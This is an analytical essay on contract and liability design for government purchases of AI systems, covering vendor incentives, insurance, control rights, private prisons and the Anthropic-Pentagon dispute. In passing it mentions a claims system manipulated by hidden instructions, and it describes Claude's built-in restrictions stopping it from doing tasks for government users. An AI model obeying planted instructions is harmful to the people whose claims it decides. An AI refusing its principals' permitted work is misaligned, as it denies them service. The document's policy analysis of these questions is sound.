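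A vendor can do something similar without an options market. Suppose it saves $200,000 a year by skipping safety work, which raises the yearly chance of a $200 million loss, perhaps through mass fraud, by 0.5 percentage points. Skipping the work adds $1 million a year in expected harm, five times what the vendor saves. Yet there is a 97.5% chance that skipping it for five years causes no disaster.

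The $1 million fee is again far too small to change the vendor's choice. If a bonus for each clean year were the only incentive, it would have to reach $40 million, four times the yearly price of the contract, and the agency would pay it almost every year.

Paying the bonus later does not solve this. In a later paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that postponed bonuses and clawbacks, which take back money already paid, still leave room for gaming unless investors can see what the manager is doing. No payment rule based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones, and Foster and Young find that even outright penalties leave substantial room for gaming. Similarly, a buyer would need to see an AI vendor's safety work, because years without a failure are weak evidence of safety.

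### When the seller cannot pay for the harm

A penalty can be too weak to make the vendor do the safety work, because the vendor can lose no more than it has. This is a drawback of penalties, which look cheaper than bonuses because the agency would rarely have to collect them. If the vendor could pay at most $20 million, skipping the work would add 0.5% × $20 million = $0.1 million a year to the damages it expects to pay, half of what it would save. It would therefore skip the work, even though a court would order it to pay for the whole loss.

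*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses sellers and others who are too poor to pay for the harm they may cause. If someone spends *x* on care, an accident happens with probability *p*(*x*) and causes harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Someone who is indifferent to risk and has assets of *y*, less than *h*, instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, and so takes too little care. They may also take on work that they should not. The table applies this to the claims vendor, whose safety work costs $0.2 million a year.

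| Most the vendor can lose in a disaster | Expected yearly cost of skipping the work | Vendor's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.05 million | Skip it |
| $20 million | $0.10 million | Skip it |
| $40 million | $0.20 million | Either |
| $200 million | $1.00 million | Do it |

Making a vendor liable only when it is at fault gives it more reason to do safety work than making it liable for every disaster. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.5% with the safety work and 1% without it. If the vendor has to pay for every disaster, doing the work lowers its expected payments from $0.2 million to $0.1 million. If it owes nothing after doing the agreed work, it saves the entire $0.2 million, which just covers the cost of the work. Shavell finds that, in general, a fault rule brings about proper care at lower levels of vendor wealth than liability for every disaster does. The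 difficulty is proving fault. NASA would have had to show that Thiokol's booster joint breached its specifications, and it settled instead. An agency relying on fault should therefore list the safety work in the contract and require the vendor to keep records of it.

### The best contract for large, rare losses

*Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) works out the best long-term contract for a seller with no money of its own, when the buyer can see losses but not whether the seller takes care. Losses arrive at random, at a rate of λ a year if the seller takes care and λ + Δλ if it doesn't. Carelessness is worth *B* a year to the seller.

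The seller's stake is the value of all the pay it can still expect. Over a short time d*t*, carelessness gains it *B*·d*t* and adds Δλ·d*t* to the chance of a loss. If each loss cuts the stake by *H*, the seller takes care only when

*H* ≥ *B*/Δλ

For the claims vendor, this is $0.2 million divided by 0.005, or $40 million, as in the table. The vendor can cover half with its own $20 million, but the other half has to come from pay it has not yet received. The agency could use a holdback, which is pay that it withholds for a period and keeps if a failure is discovered. The holdback would have to reach $20 million, the full contract price for two years.

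Under the best contract, the seller starts on probation, unpaid, while its stake grows. After a long enough run without losses, the seller gets more work, and after a longer run it gets paid. The work grows before pay starts because growth gives the two sides more to share, which makes waiting for pay less costly. After a loss, pay stops and the stake drops by *B*/Δλ. The buyer doesn't cut the stake further because a low stake may force the two sides to shrink a profitable operation.

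The operation has to shrink when the remaining stake is too small to deter carelessness at full size. Suppose the claims vendor's stake is $60 million, counting its own wealth, and a disaster reduces it to $20 million. The vendor can't lose another $40 million, so its stake no longer deters it from skipping the safety work. Biais and colleagues assume that the gain from carelessness is proportional to the size of the operation. At half size, the vendor saves only $0.1 million by skipping the work, and a $20 million stake is enough to deter it. The agency would therefore send it half as many claims until its stake recovered. By the same arithmetic, an agency that began at half volume would need no holdback.

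That assumption suits factories better than software. Attacking and retraining a model may cost about the same whether it handles 50,000 claims or 100,000. If the vendor still saves $0.2 million at half volume, it still needs a $40 million stake. Cutting the volume then limits the damage but doesn't strengthen the vendor's incentive.

The contract is also hard to stick to. It makes care worthwhile for the vendor, so both sides know that any loss is bad luck. The buyer must impose the penalty anyway, or the vendor will stop taking care. Biais and colleagues assume that both sides can commit to this. Officials who rarely withheld award fees even for poor work might find it hard to take $40 million from a vendor that had done nothing wrong.

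Delaying payment also costs money, since sellers in the model are less patient than buyers. If the vendor raises money at 10% a year and the held-back $20 million earns 3% in an account, the delay costs the vendor $1.4 million a year, which it will add to its price. The safety work avoids $1 million of harm a year and costs $0.2 million, a net benefit of $0.8 million. At these rates, the holdback costs more than the safety work is worth. It would be worthwhile only if the gap between the two interest rates were below four percentage points.

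### Holdbacks, bonds and guarantees

The vendor also has to stay in business while it waits to be paid. If running the system costs it $8 million a year and the agency pays nothing for two years, it spends $16 million of its own money. It then has $4 million left and $20 million owed to it, a total stake of $24 million instead of $40 million. A more common holdback, such as 10% of each year's price for three years, would never exceed $3 million. That may be enough to make a vendor repair common faults, but it has little effect on a one-in-200 risk.

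Late discovery increases the holdback needed. If half of all disasters come to light only after the agency has released the money, the holdback is at risk in only half of the cases. It would then have to be $40 million, on top of the vendor's own $20 million, to have the same effect. The agency should set the holding period by how long failures take to surface. A slanted case summary may come to light only when a tribunal hears the appeal, and a hidden payment may come to light only at an audit.

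A clawback lets the vendor get its money on time. But a vendor that has paid out its profits to its owners may have nothing left to return, so a clawback adds little to ordinary liability unless the contract also requires the vendor to keep the money available for repayment.

A bond, which is money the vendor deposits at the start, ensures that the agency can collect, but it doesn't raise the amount at risk if it comes out of the same $20 million. The same limit applies to an indemnity, the vendor's promise to cover claims that other people bring against the agency. A warranty, which obliges the vendor to repair defects or refund the price, is most useful for failures that happen often and that the vendor can afford to cover.

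To put more money at risk, the agency needs a richer party to guarantee the vendor's promise. Shavell suggests extending liability to others who have assets and can control what the injurer does. The agency could demand a guarantee from the parent company if the vendor is a small subsidiary, or from the model's developer if the vendor resells another company's model. The developer is the better guarantor for faults in the model because it can fix them.

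The agency could instead accept bids only from vendors with at least $40 million in assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that such a rule keeps out the parties with the weakest incentives, but also some whose work would be worth more than the harm they might cause. The best threshold is therefore always below the full harm. The rule doesn't make anyone who meets it more careful. In the claims market, it would favour large vendors over small ones, including small ones that are unusually good at safety.

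All these terms penalise the vendor when a disaster happens, but a much smaller penalty is enough if it applies to skipping the safety work. If an audit has a 10% chance each year of discovering that the vendor skipped the work, a $2 million penalty outweighs what the vendor saves by skipping it, and the vendor can afford to pay. The agency would still have to pay for the audits and check the quality of the work as well as whether it was done.

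### Does insurance make the vendor more careful?

Insurance could compensate the victims of a disaster when the vendor can't, but the vendor has little reason to buy enough of it. If a vendor with $20 million in assets bought $200 million of cover, nine-tenths of its premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. Shavell shows that an injurer who is indifferent to risk and cannot pay for the full harm will buy no cover, so the agency would have to require it.

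Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful the vendor is. In the example with a 0.5% risk for careful vendors and 1% for careless ones, a fair premium for full cover is $1 million a year with the safety work and $2 million without it. The vendor does the work because spending $0.2 million on it saves $1 million in premiums. It would have the same incentive if it could pay for the entire loss itself.

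If the insurer can't tell whether the vendor is taking care, it charges the same premium either way. The vendor no longer stands to lose even its own $20 million, and in Shavell's model it takes no care at all. Shavell adds in a later paper that paying the premium reduces the assets a party has at stake. Compulsory insurance can then do worse than a simple minimum-asset rule. A partial remedy is a deductible, which makes the vendor pay the first part of any loss. A $20 million deductible restores the incentive the vendor had without insurance, which was only half the incentive needed.

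An agency that requires insurance should find out how the insurer sets the premium. If the insurer relies on a questionnaire about the vendor's policies, it might charge a careful vendor and a careless one the same amount. An insurer that tests the system and inspects the vendor's safety records is more likely to tell them apart, and it has its own money at stake, unlike a tester whom the vendor pays. It still has to price a rare event without a long history of such events. If many of its customers use the same model, one flaw could lead them all to file claims at once.

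### What AI vendors and insurers have offered

Even vendors with billions of dollars usually limit what they can lose. Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's services agreement, both in their 2025 versions, generally cap liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, which is $10 million for the claims contract. With that cap, a company that could pay for a $200 million disaster would have an expected penalty of $50,000 a year for skipping the safety work, even less than the vendor with only $20 million. Both companies also promise to defend business customers against certain legal claims, chiefly that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, but this would not help an agency that had paid thousands of fraudulent claims.

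Some insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use or development of AI, for some management and professional liability policies. An agency that asks for proof of insurance should read the exclusions, because a vendor may hold a large liability policy that doesn't cover the system it is selling.

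Others have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for legal claims that arise when an AI system underperforms. The *Financial Times* reported that the policy would pay if the system did worse than expected, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. This trigger suits gradual decline, but a single disastrous manipulation might leave average accuracy unchanged. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. This is closer to Shavell's favourable case, provided that the auditors can tell good safety work from bad.

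The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. One disaster of the size in the claims example would use up two-thirds of the $300 million. An agency that buys from a rich developer may gain more by negotiating a higher liability cap than by asking for insurance. In this example, the agency would have to raise the cap from $10 million to at least $40 million to give the developer a financial reason to do the safety work.

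## Who should decide what the contract did not foresee?

Suppose claimants start sending their own AI agents to argue with the claims system, and the contract does not mention this. The vendor wants to retrain the model, but the agency wants to go back to last month's version until it understands the problem. The outcome depends on who holds the residual control right, which is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Fees, penalties and holdbacks don't settle the disagreement, because they apply to events that the two sides listed in advance.

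### Why control affects investment

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) defined owning an asset as holding the residual right to control it. When something unforeseen happens, the two sides can renegotiate and will often reach a sensible decision whoever owns the asset. But the owner bargains from a stronger position, and both sides know this when they decide how much to invest, perhaps years earlier.

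Suppose the vendor can spend $300,000 now on a tool for handling claimants' agents. The tool will be worth $500,000 to the agency next year, but nobody can yet describe it well enough to put it in the contract, so the two sides will bargain over the price once it exists. If the agency owns everything the vendor builds under the contract, the vendor can't sell the tool elsewhere. It would get half the value, $250,000, and lose money by building the tool. If the vendor owns the tool and could sell it to someone else for $200,000, it gets that amount plus half of the remaining $300,000, or $350,000 in total, so it builds the tool.

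Giving the vendor control can discourage the agency's own investment. The agency might spend $300,000 reorganising its records around the claims system, for a benefit of $500,000. If the vendor could withdraw the system, it could demand half that benefit, and the agency would be better off not reorganising. Grossman and Hart conclude that control should go to the side whose investment matters more.

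Hart and John Moore (1990) extended the theory to many people and assets in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*. In their analysis, no more than one party should have a veto over an asset. A clause requiring both the vendor and the agency to approve every change to the model lets each hold up the other, even though it may look fair.

### A seller that can cut costs

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, applied this theory to public services. A government can employ a manager to run a facility such as a prison, or it can pay a private firm that controls the facility. Whoever runs it can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which harms quality, and effort *i* into improving quality. The government's benefit *B* and the manager's cost *C* are

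*B* = *B*₀ − *b*(*e*) + *q*(*i*) and *C* = *C*₀ − *c*(*e*)

Here *c*(*e*) is the money saved, *b*(*e*) is the quality lost by saving it, and *q*(*i*) is the gain from improvements after paying for them. The efforts also cost the manager *e* + *i*. Both sides can see all this but can't prove it to a court, and neither the cuts nor the improvements breach the contract.

If a contract could specify both efforts, the two sides would maximise *c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *q*(*i*) − *e* − *i*. This gives the first-best conditions:

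*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1 and *q*′(*i*) = 1

A private seller can cut costs without asking anyone. It keeps all the savings and bears none of the harm. To profit from an improvement, though, it has to persuade the government to pay more, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. The seller therefore chooses

*c*′(*e*) = 1 and ½*q*′(*i*) = 1

The first condition no longer includes the harm *b*′, so the seller cuts too much. The seller also improves quality too little, because it receives only half the benefit.

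A government employee needs permission for both kinds of change, so the two sides bargain over the saving minus the harm. But the government could carry out part of the employee's idea with somebody else. If λ is the share of the gain that depends on this particular employee, the conditions are

(λ/2)[*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*)] = 1 and (λ/2)*q*′(*i*) = 1

The employee takes the harm into account but does too little of both kinds of work. Private control strengthens incentives, including the incentive to do damage.

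The table applies these conditions to an invented case, where "seller" means private control and "buyer" means public control. With amounts in millions of dollars, effort *e* saves 2√*e*, effort *i* raises quality by 2√*i*, and λ is 0.5.

| Quality lost per $1 saved | Who controls changes | Cost savings | Net change in quality | Joint gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | Seller | $2.00m | +$0.60m | $1.35m |
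| $0.20 | Buyer | $0.40m | +$0.42m | $0.72m |
| $0.20 | Nobody needs to: the contract specifies both efforts | $1.60m | +$1.68m | $1.64m |
| $0.80 | Seller | $2.00m | −$0.60m | $0.15m |
| $0.80 | Buyer | $0.10m | +$0.42m | $0.46m |
| $0.80 | Nobody needs to: the contract specifies both efforts | $0.40m | +$1.68m | $1.04m |

Seller control lowers costs in both cases but can raise or lower quality, as Hart and colleagues prove in general. With these numbers, seller control is better as long as each dollar saved reduces quality by less than about 63 cents. If the employee were irreplaceable (λ = 1), the threshold would fall to 33 cents, because buyer control would then bring as much quality improvement as seller control.

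Private supply is therefore better when cost cuts do little harm, or when there is little to cut and public employees have weak reasons to improve anything. Hart and colleagues give rubbish collection as an example of the first case. They also favour private weapons makers, because innovation in weapons matters a great deal and a contract can require a weapon to meet well-specified performance tests. Competition strengthens the case for private supply if customers can judge quality and leave a bad supplier.

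Some of the model's assumptions fit AI safety badly. It rules out cost cuts that do more harm than they save, as when the claims vendor skips safety work. Dropping this assumption strengthens the case for buyer control. The model also assumes that the buyer sees each cut, but an agency can't object to a change if it isn't told about it. Economists also dispute why public managers have weak incentives. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* argues that weak incentives result from the managers' lack of control rights and from governments' readiness to cover losses, so λ should not be a separate assumption.

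### What happened in private prisons

Hart and colleagues tested their reasoning against the limited evidence on American prisons available in the 1990s. Private prisons cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner than public ones. Public guards earned about 15% more than private guards, and labour made up two-thirds of costs, so the wage gap accounts for roughly the whole difference.

Contracts covered a lot. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards for adult institutions, and its rules on food even covered calorie intake and the time between meals. But its standard on force only restricted guards to using it as a last resort, for "justifiable" self-defence and a few other purposes. The standards also left contractors wide discretion over whom to hire.

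A Tennessee government study compared one private prison with two public ones over 15 months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at the public prisons. It also reported 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6. The state still rated all three prisons highly and warned that the prisons might report incidents differently.

In New Jersey, a company called ESMOR submitted a low bid that assumed low wages and won a contract to detain immigrants. The contract specified what kinds of workers ESMOR should hire, but the company hired former warehouse guards without violating those terms. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also plainly breached its training requirements, which the government had not enforced, and a more complete contract would not have solved that part of the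 problem.

*Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Anita Mukherjee, 2021) later provided better evidence. It used sudden changes in prison capacity in Mississippi, which moved prisoners into private prisons for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Those in private prisons served about 90 days longer, or nearly 5% of the average sentence. The extra time cancelled half the savings from contracting and did not noticeably change how many prisoners reoffended.

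The delay was linked to conduct violations, which can postpone release and were more common in private prisons. The state paid the contractor for each occupied bed per day, so the company could earn money when a guard reported a prisoner. No contract can specify exactly when a guard should report an insolent remark. Guards may have reported more violations because it was profitable, but prisoners may also have behaved worse because the staff were fewer or less experienced. Both explanations involve a contractor using its discretion at the state's expense, though only the first requires anyone to have prolonged sentences for profit.

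Other studies found problems with quality. The US Justice Department's Inspector General (2016) compared 14 federal contract prisons with 14 government-run prisons and found more safety and security incidents per prisoner at the contract prisons in most categories. However, the contract prisons mainly held foreign citizens, so the populations differed. Patrick Bayer and David Pozen (2005) studied juvenile facilities in Florida and found that for-profit ones were cheaper but had higher reoffending rates. The cost of the extra reoffending cancelled their savings relative to nonprofit facilities.

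The prediction that private control lowers costs has held up fairly well. Most of the evidence suggests some harm to quality, but the size of the harm varies by measure, and Mukherjee's result on reoffending differs from Bayer and Pozen's. Mukherjee's study is the most useful for buyers of AI because it shows how an ordinary payment term can influence a decision that the contract leaves to the seller.

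### Five decisions in an AI contract

An agency that buys an AI system does not have to choose between running everything and controlling nothing. It can divide the control rights.

| Decision | Danger if the seller decides | Danger if the buyer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model | A cheaper model replaces the one the buyer tested | An urgent security fix waits for approval |
| Refuse a use | The system is unavailable when the buyer needs it | The buyer overrides a safeguard that protects other people |
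| Roll back a version | A faulty update stays because the old version costs more to run | Old weaknesses return |
| Inspect the system and its records | The buyer sees only flattering evidence | Trade secrets leak, or the seller keeps fewer records |
| Stop the service | The seller can threaten a shutdown to raise its price | The buyer can abandon the system after the seller has invested in it |

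Who controls changes has a large effect on bargaining. Suppose the vendor finds a change that would save it $300,000 but cost the agency $500,000 in bad decisions. If the vendor may make the change without permission, the agency will pay it not to. Dropping the change leaves the two sides $200,000 better off together, and if they split that gain equally, the agency pays $400,000 ($300,000 for the vendor's lost savings plus half the gain). The vendor therefore earns more by inventing a harmful change and shelving it than by making it. If the agency can veto changes, it pays nothing, and the vendor has no reason to look for such changes.

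The veto can also discourage the vendor from developing worthwhile safeguards. Suppose a new safeguard would cost $150,000 to develop and benefit the agency by $400,000. A vendor that controls the system can expect half of that benefit, $200,000, and develops the safeguard. Under buyer control with λ = 0.5, the vendor expects $100,000 and doesn't. The agency could solve this by paying for the development separately, but only if one side thinks of the safeguard beforehand.

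Neither arrangement works if the vendor can change the model secretly, so the agency needs notice of changes and a right to inspect for a veto to be much use. An emergency exception would let the vendor install a security fix immediately and let the agency reverse it later.

The seller's right to refuse a use, over which Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed, raises a different problem. Hart and colleagues mostly assume that the buyer acts for everyone in society except the seller. If so, a safeguard that the buyer wants to remove isn't worth keeping. But a buyer may misjudge what a system can do safely, or want to use it against people who have no say in the contract. A seller that can refuse may protect those people, or it may impose its own views on a buyer that answers to voters.

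### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025, the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how relations then broke down.

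In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits, but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the service. Anthropic refused on February 26.

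The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. A formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4, the Pentagon official who had written the case for the designation sent Anthropic new contract language and said the two sides were "very close".

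Anthropic justified the limits partly by what it knew about its product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company acknowledged that the government makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

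The Pentagon argued that a private company should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Its officials cited a December 2025 meeting at which, they said, Anthropic had suggested that commanders could call the company in real time to request an exception. They also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises media reports that identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

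Hart and colleagues provide some support for the Pentagon's position. They argue that governments should not privatise armed forces, because a company could withhold weapons in an emergency to extract money. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but might have to wait for a company to breach its contract before acting against it. An AI system that commanders depend on could give its supplier similar power.

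The comparison fits this case only partly, because Anthropic had little power over the models it had already delivered. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not view the Pentagon's prompts, and Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not alter or shut down a deployed model. Its limits on use were contractual promises that it had no technical means of enforcing, and it might not have found out if the Pentagon had broken them.

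### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had used two laws to designate Anthropic, and a different court reviewed each designation. The law before the California court covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27, 2026, the court ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The court also found that the government had acted without giving Anthropic a hearing, and it set the designation aside. It accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy from another company.

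On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so no bad motive is necessary.

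The majority in Washington said it did not dispute the California court's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about the government's reasons. The California court saw the government as retaliating for speech, while the majority saw it as a buyer excluding a seller that had refused an essential term.

The courts also emphasised different control rights. The California court looked mainly at the delivered model, which Anthropic could not alter, while the appeals court looked at the next one. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This gives the seller real control, since a buyer that rejects every update is left with an ageing system. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each new model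 before approving it for use. Every developer also trains new versions of its own models, so this power doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The majority had a stronger point about uncertainty. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and the two sides had disagreed about what the contract allowed during a military operation. A buyer in that position has good reason to change suppliers, but that does not settle whether it also has reason to call the supplier a security threat. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying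 on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

The threat of a designation changes the bargaining much more than the threat of losing a contract. A vendor that refuses a term normally risks only the sale, which here was worth up to $200 million. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A vendor that valued a safeguard at $500 million would give up the sale to keep it, but might drop the safeguard to avoid a designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. CCIA has an interest in the outcome, but Henderson made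 a similar point about whichever company replaces Anthropic.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

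### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its published terms allowed use for all lawful purposes but barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

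OpenAI's limit on weapons gives the Pentagon more freedom than Anthropic's did, because it depends on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. But OpenAI kept more technical control. It said it would run the models through its cloud, keep its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his employees. If the Pentagon's main worry had been a vendor interfering with a running system, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it at least as much as Anthropic's.

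Other companies seem to have accepted less. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. In April, The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly stated that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. It also reportedly required Google to help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. On those terms, the buyer decides both how to use the system and how far its safeguards apply. (A later section covers a General Services Administration clause on the same subject.)

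Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised the concerns Anthropic did. Such competition protects the buyer from a seller that would exploit the buyer's dependence on it. But it may leave people outside the contract less protected, since a safeguard that one seller insists on disappears when the buyer switches to a seller that doesn't. If the public wants a limit to hold whichever company wins the contract, it needs a law that applies to all of them.

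### Law and custom as part of the contract

The phrase "all lawful uses" fills gaps by referring to whatever the law allows instead of listing permitted uses. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that ordinary contracts depend on outside support like this much more than they appear to. Their example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise doesn't mention rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop. Law and shared custom supply the missing terms, so the buyer need not pay for rotten peas.

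Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see this as a model for AI systems too. A human claims officer told to close cases quickly knows not to shred the difficult ones, even if nobody says so. They propose research into AI that could fill in such implied terms for itself, as people do. Until buyers can rely on that, they need their contracts with vendors to state those terms.

A contract that relies on outside law and custom to fill its gaps works only as well as that law and custom. If Amodei is right that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind, a clause permitting all lawful uses also permits uses that lawmakers have not yet considered. A promise of "reasonable care" is weak for a similar reason. A court can usually judge a surgeon's care by asking what competent surgeons do, but AI vendors have few settled practices to compare, and their practices change quickly.

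American courts have two well-known ways to decide what a contract did not foresee, both from the judge Learned Hand. In a 1932 case about tugboats that had lost their cargo in a storm, he held that the owners should have fitted working radios even though most of the industry had not. An AI vendor that skipped a test therefore may not be able to defend itself by showing that its competitors skipped it too. In a 1947 case, he proposed that a precaution is required when it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm.

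The claims vendor's safety work, at $200,000 a year, easily passes that test if it lowers the yearly chance of a $200 million disaster by 0.5 percentage points, as in the earlier example. If the true reduction were less than 0.1 points, reasonable care would not require the work. The vendor could argue that the reduction was that small, and no realistic number of years in service would provide enough data to tell.

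Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose, expecting someone with better information to fill it later. "Reasonable care" can work this way for attacks nobody has thought of yet. The contract can guide the adjudicator by naming a published standard, including its later versions, and by sending technical disputes to an expert whom both sides accept. It should also list the safety work the agency already knows it wants, and state that the list is a minimum. Otherwise the vendor could do everything on the list, ignore the first claimant who sends an AI agent, and argue that it had taken reasonable care.

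## What do contracts for AI systems reward today?

If the benefits agency were part of the US federal government, it could start from existing safety terms. Federal rules cover how it should test an AI system, and a standard clause sets out when the vendor must warn it about changes. But hardly any of these terms pay a vendor more for a safer system. Under private contracts, vendors mostly charge by usage, and sometimes by the number of tasks the system completes.

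### What federal buyers must test and may reward

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-22, sets out how federal agencies should buy AI. It covers most purchases outside intelligence and national security systems, and it strongly encourages performance-based techniques. Under these techniques, an agency describes the outcome it wants, plans how to monitor quality, and can attach incentives to the metrics in that plan.

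Before adding an incentive, agencies must consider whether the metrics are "correctly tied to desired business and mission outcomes" and can adequately measure baseline performance. The job-training centres show why the metrics need to match the desired outcomes. The benefits agency would need a baseline because it could not pay for an improvement without knowing how often its system already obeys hidden instructions. The memorandum suggests incentives for performance and for interoperability (the ability to work with other systems), but does not mention incentives for safety.

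The memorandum's rules on testing are firmer. Contracts must let the agency monitor the system regularly, and independent evaluations must use data that the agency has defined. The memorandum recommends, but does not require, that this data resemble real use and be kept from the vendor, so an agency could comply while using a test that its vendor has already seen. An agency may also let the vendor run the tests, provided the agency monitors them closely and gets enough detail to verify or reproduce the results where practicable.

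Vought also encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before they deploy a new version, or return to the old version if the new one fails. This gives the buyer some control over updates without requiring it to foresee what will go wrong. Agencies must therefore monitor the systems they buy, but they can choose whether the vendor's pay depends on what they find.

### One clause in three versions

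The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many federal agencies use, has written more detailed terms in clause 552.239-7001. It published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a revision in June. The final text took effect on October 19.

The table compares the three versions. Two law firm alerts, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), describe the June version. The final column draws on *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

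| Subject | March draft | June revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The government may run its own benchmarks on the working system at any time and keep them secret | Same right, but the government must disclose the basis for acting against a vendor over bias | Same right to test; the vendor must make best efforts to supply the tools |
| Model changes | 30 days' access to a major new version before the old one goes, or 15 for a minor one; notice within 7 days of identifying weaker safeguards | 30 days' notice of planned material changes; 7 days for changes that may raise safety concerns | 30 or 15 days' access to the new version; notice within 7 days of identifying weaker safeguards |
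| Reporting | Security incidents within 72 hours | Unchanged | Material violations of the clause within 72 hours |
| Vendor's own terms | The clause overrides them, and the system must not refuse work because of the vendor's discretionary policies | The clause still overrides them, but the ban on refusals is gone | The clause overrides conflicting terms |
| Remedies | Suspension until the vendor fixes the problem; removal costs if the vendor breaches the "unbiased AI principles" | Removal costs only after written notice and a chance to fix the breach, with a cap set in each contract | Suspension at any time; removal costs capped at 25% of the order |

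The access periods are weaker than they look, because the vendor only has to use reasonable efforts to provide them.

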